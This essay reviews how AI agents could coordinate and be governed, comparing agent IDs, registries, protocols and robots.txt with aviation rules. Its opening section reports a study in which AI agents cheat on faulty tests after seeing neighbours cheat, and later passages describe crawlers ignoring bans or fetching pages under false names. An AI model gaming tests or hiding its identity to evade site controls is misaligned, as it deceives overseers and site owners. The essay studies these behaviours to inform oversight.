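Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test whether cheating spreads. Each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours but was not told whether that work had been accepted. Every network included one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Of agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

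The planted cheater can't have directly caused all the cheating, because only six of the 191 other agents in each network could see its work, and about 21 (11 per cent) cheated. Some probably cheated because they saw honest neighbours fail. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0 to 14 per cent. Cheating also depended heavily on the problem, since none of the 3,055 agents that worked on a second problem in these networks cheated.

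Cheating of this kind is not a convention in Lewis's sense, because an agent passes the faulty test whether or not anyone else cheats. A teammate's example seems to both give permission and show how to cheat. Agents were more likely to copy the same cheat when it was marked as accepted, which suggests permission. But many copied it even when it was marked as rejected, which suggests they were also learning a method.

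Models differed greatly in how they responded to seeing one accepted cheat. Cheating rose from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But the ranking may depend on the task, since Vaid notes that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did in another study.

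Warnings helped most when they came early. In the networks, messages from the honest agents held cheating to 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent when those agents stayed silent. In small teams, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82 per cent if the record already showed it as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see, and making sure that warnings reach the team before the work is accepted.

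## Identity, registration and traffic rules proposed for AI agents

In most of these experiments, one person or company ran all the agents and could give them the same rule for picking up forks or claiming tasks. Nobody can do that for agents that belong to thousands of owners and meet on the open internet. For these agents, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose shared systems outside the agents themselves in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. They compare training an agent to training a driver, and the shared systems to traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras.

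*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of agents can go wrong. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but still fail to cooperate. In conflict, they fail to cooperate because their goals differ. In collusion, agents that should compete, such as sellers in a market, cooperate instead. Aviation's collision rules deal almost entirely with miscoordination, since both pilots want to avoid hitting each other.

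| Proposal for AI agents | Closest aviation device | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ID | Tail number, transponder address | A single authority that issues the numbers |
| Certificate | Airworthiness certificate | Reliable tests of what an agent will do |
| Registry | Discovery service for drone flight plans | Notice of what each agent is about to use |
| Messaging protocol | Radio calls, TCAS messages | A rule for who yields |
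| Separate channel for agents | Ground stop, when a service closes the channel | A way to make agents use it |
| Incident reports | Confidential reporting by crews | Someone obliged to act on them |

### Identifying an agent

Chan and colleagues define an agent ID as an identifier for one running copy of an agent, with its own user, memory and tools. They liken it to an aircraft's tail number. Each copy needs its own ID because two copies of the same program can serve different people and behave differently. The ID can also carry certificates and a link to a legally responsible person or company, which need not be public.

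An ID is a fair tie-break only if owners can't register as many as they like. Suppose the agent with the lower ID won, as in TCAS, but IDs were assigned at random. An owner who registered 99 agents for a single job would beat a rival with one agent 99 times in 100. A registry that recorded who owned each agent could prevent this by giving every owner one ID per contest.

The review *AI Identity* (2026) found no existing standard that covers an agent's identity from beginning to end. The most mature option gives programs short-lived credentials that prove what they are, but not what they are allowed to do. OAuth, the standard behind "sign in with" buttons, lets a user authorise one agent to act for them. But if a traveller's agent passes a hotel booking to another company's agent, the hotel can't easily trace the second agent's authority back to the traveller, because OAuth has no way to link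 one authorisation to the next.

### Registries and messages

Several groups have proposed registries. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) adds a registry's name to an agent's existing name, so "shopper17" might become "shopper17, registry A". The registry can check that an applicant controls the name by sending it a random number to sign with a secret key. *TessIndex* (2026) ties each agent to an accountable owner, with one record in a central database and another on a blockchain. In *OpenAgenet* (2026), registrars validate applications, and root nodes verify and publish the results.

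These schemes compete, whereas all transponder addresses come from one scheme, in which ICAO gives each country a block of numbers. The *ARD Specification* deals with part of this problem by describing how to search for agents and tools across several registries. These registries mainly help an agent find others that can do something for it, while the discovery service for drones shows who else plans to use the same airspace.

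Once agents have found each other, they need a common language. According to *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026), the main protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other. An industry body, the AAIF, oversees protocols to keep companies from splitting the field into incompatible systems.

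Under the A2A protocol, each agent publishes a card describing its identity and abilities. According to *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026), agents then exchange structured messages about a task, and each keeps its own record of the task's progress. The record shows whether the task is under way, complete, or waiting for information or a person's approval. Two agents could use these messages to negotiate who goes first, but the protocol has no right-of-way rule for when they can't agree. It also leaves decisions about identity and authority to other protocols, as *AI Identity* points out.

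### Official standards

Government standards were still at an early stage in late 2026. In the United States, NIST, the national standards institute, began an initiative to support industry standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), in which it asked companies basic questions such as how they might identify agents on their own systems. By October, NIST staff had moved on to general principles, in Booth's post *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

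The project leaves out the hardest case, which is managing access for outside agents from untrusted sources, though later versions might include it, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. It resembles a rule for one airline's own fleet more than a rule of the air. A US intelligence official said in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) that even within government, agencies had no unified way to establish an agent's identity.

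### Reserving a resource and halting an agent

Chan and colleagues' catalogue, which they call incomplete, contains nothing like a drone's operational intent or an airline's slot. An agent that wanted 10,000 pages from an archive could declare this in advance. If the archive could spare 50 pages a second, the job would take 200 seconds, and a second agent with the same request could start when the first finished. The catalogue does include commitment devices, such as a deposit held by a third party, which would be useful here. An agent could forfeit its deposit for time it reserved but didn't use, which would work like a fee on drone operators' unused reservations.

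The proposals for stopping agents are more developed. An agent channel is a separate entrance for agents to a website or other service. If a malicious instruction began to spread from agent to agent, the service could close that entrance and keep serving people. This stops only the agents that use the channel, so Chan and colleagues suggest attracting agents to it with looser limits on the number of requests.

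An oversight layer monitors a single agent and lets a person or another program reject the agent's actions. Nvidia has released a similar platform, which controls an agent's authority and access while it runs (Jadhav, 2026, *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*). Chan and colleagues warn that people may ignore warnings that come too often, a danger air traffic controllers also face.

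Stopping an agent may not stop the sub-agents it has started. If it has started five and each of those has started five more, 30 could still be running. Linked IDs would let an operator find them all. A halted agent can also leave a resource locked, as Cursor's crashed coding agents did.

People can often undo an agent's actions, a remedy that aircraft lack. A bank can reverse a payment, and software can return to a saved state. But easy reversals may make owners less careful, and some actions, such as revealing a secret, are permanent. Agents that people run on their own computers are harder to monitor, so Chan and colleagues suggest that the agents and companies that deal with them should report incidents.

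### robots.txt: a rule without enforcement

Under a web convention dating from 1994, a site can post a file called robots.txt that lists which automated visitors may fetch which pages and, in many cases, how long they should wait between requests. Visitors state their own names, and nothing forces them to read or obey the file.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested the rule on a busy website at Duke University. They posted three new versions of the file for two weeks each. The first asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, the second limited most bots to one section of the site, and the third banned most of them entirely. These are the shares of visits that complied, for all the bots together and for some that serve AI companies:

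| Bot | 30-second wait | One section only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bots, weighted by visits | 62% | 31% | 26% |
| Amazonbot | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 40% | 0% | 3% |

The researchers conclude that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules. The averages support this, but many bots already left 30 seconds between pages before they were asked to. In the study's significance tests, only 6 of 27 bots waited significantly more often after the request, while 12 complied significantly more with the full ban. The ban therefore changed the behaviour of more bots than the request to wait did, even though most visits broke the ban.

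The figure for waiting is also generous because the researchers measured delays separately for each internet address and counted any address that visited only once as compliant. A crawler that sent each request from a new address would have scored 100 per cent however quickly it sent them.

Companies did not always keep their promises to obey robots.txt. In an earlier study of seven AI crawlers, cited by the Duke researchers, all six whose companies had promised to respect the file did so. But Applebot hardly responded to the ban, although Apple had made the same promise. Some bots never checked the file, including 15 of the 47 in the test of the full ban.

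Other visitors may have used false names. Of 9,103 requests made under the name Googlebot, 33 came from outside Google's network. The researchers found similar signs for 18 bots. The university already filtered out some impostors, so they may be more common on other sites.

Many site owners don't use the rule against AI crawlers either. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) found that 82 per cent of the sites of 569 start-ups had no robots.txt file or named no AI crawler in it. Some owners may want the visits. Others face a poor choice when a bot has several purposes, because banning it to keep pages out of AI training can also remove the site from search results. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that such bots make more than a third of crawler requests.

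### The load on shared sites

Bandwidth use on Wikipedia and its sister projects has risen 50 per cent since January 2024, largely because of bots, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*. Foundation staff wrote in The Signpost (2025), a newspaper for Wikipedia's editors, that bots account for about 35 per cent of page views but at least 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic. By those figures, a bot's page view causes at least 3.4 times as much expensive traffic as a person's. This is probably because bots fetch many rarely read pages, which the site can't serve from its cached copies of popular ones.

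Much of this load is avoidable because Wikipedia offers its content as bulk downloads. The programmer Willison (2025) argues that companies have no excuse for crawling it page by page. Wikimedia has also negotiated deals to sell access to Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others. *Mining the commons* acknowledges that this can recover costs but cautions that it comes close to closing off a shared resource.

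Crawlers can overload a site even if they all obey robots.txt, because its waiting rule limits each visitor separately. If each crawler waits 30 seconds between pages, 30 crawlers send the site one request a second and 30,000 send a thousand. A ground delay programme avoids this by dividing the airport's total capacity among the flights.

### When declaring yourself is a disadvantage

Websites may block agents that identify themselves as automated. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) tested two programs that openly did so on 555 merchants' sites. Neither could read the home page at 105 of them, or 19 per cent. Among the 35 travel sites, the share was 43 per cent. The survey didn't test undeclared agents on the same sites, so it can't show how many would have let one in.

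Still, a refusal gives developers a reason to hide, much as the old American slot rules gave airlines a reason to hide cancellations. The proposed US drone rule would reward openness by giving priority to pilots who broadcast their position. In August 2025, the internet company Cloudflare documented Perplexity fetching pages under undeclared names from sites that had banned its declared crawler, according to *terms.txt*. The Duke study from earlier that year therefore shows PerplexityBot's compliance only for visits made under its own name.

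Amazon went to court over a similar problem because Perplexity's shopping agent worked inside customers' Amazon accounts without announcing itself as an AI agent. A court ordered the agent off the site in March 2026, but an appeals court lifted the order in August. As 杨 (2026) explains in *美国法院撤销智能体访问禁令 或为代理式AI创新松绑*, a report from China's *Science and Technology Daily*, the agent runs in the customer's browser and sends screenshots to Perplexity, which returns instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so the judges held that the customer was the one accessing the site. The appeals court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

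The ruling makes it harder for a site to use American computer-hacking law against an agent that accesses the site through a customer's browser. But the case isn't over, and the ruling concerns hacking law, so it doesn't settle whether agents should have to identify themselves.

### How far the comparison with aircraft holds

Aircraft are expensive and take months to build. Hammond and colleagues point out that a developer can easily copy an AI system and spread its training cost over millions of copies. Easy copying weakens any rule that limits or rewards each agent separately, such as a waiting time or a place in a lottery. Aviation's practice of setting the total first still applies if the shares go to owners, as landing slots go to airlines.

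Agents can also hide more easily than aircraft. An aircraft with a broken transponder still reflects radar and can be seen by eye, but an agent in somebody's browser can look like that person. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues cite research in which browsing agents could be identified by their behaviour, and other research in which tests designed to block them did not work reliably. Broadcasting an identity is therefore less useful than in aviation unless the receiver can verify it. As with drones, a few agents outside the system can cause much of the remaining trouble.

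Certification carries over less well from aircraft to agents. Engineers can test an aircraft type over the range of conditions in which it will fly, but an agent may behave differently when given new instructions or tools. Chan and colleagues warn that certificates can give a false sense of security. They cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one. The principle of layered checks still applies, because a service can check each request as it arrives, whatever certificate the agent has.

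Pilots can turn, climb, descend or change speed, so a short rulebook covers most encounters between aircraft. Agents can also write programs, hire other agents or try different websites, so no rulebook could list every encounter between them. But agents often compete over something simple, such as a file that only one can change at a time, and a fixed rule works well there. Most agents can also stop and try again, so it may even be good enough to settle conflicts at random.

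Two of aviation's lessons matter more for AI agents because many agents run on the same few models. First, a backup running the same software as the main system can fail along with it, as happened in Britain in 2023. Hammond and colleagues list correlated failures among similar agents as a risk. Second, similar agents tend to make the same choice, so they need a tie-break from outside their own reasoning, such as the TCAS address.

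Differences in goals are a more serious objection to the analogy. Pilots have to follow collision rules for their own safety, but a crawler can ignore robots.txt and still get the pages. Conventions that work in aviation without penalties may therefore need them online. Hammond and colleagues suggest learning from the regulation of financial markets, where participants compete and sometimes collude. Financial regulation is a better model for shopping or trading agents, while aviation is a better model for agents that merely get in each other's way.

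Others treat the problem mainly as one of computer security. NIST staff wrote in August 2026 that many of the challenges have troubled identity systems for decades. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) doesn't discuss aviation but questions whether agents always need to be identified. A service may need proof that an agent has permission to act, but not who gave that permission. Permanent identifiers could also let companies connect a person's searches for medical care, housing and a new job.

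Tracing agents and deciding which goes first require different kinds of identifier, which is a strong argument against copying the aircraft tail number everywhere. Tracing an agent after it causes harm requires a lasting link to its owner, but that link can stay sealed until an investigator needs it. Two agents deciding who goes first need only different numbers during their encounter, and a registry could issue those without revealing either agent's owner to the other.
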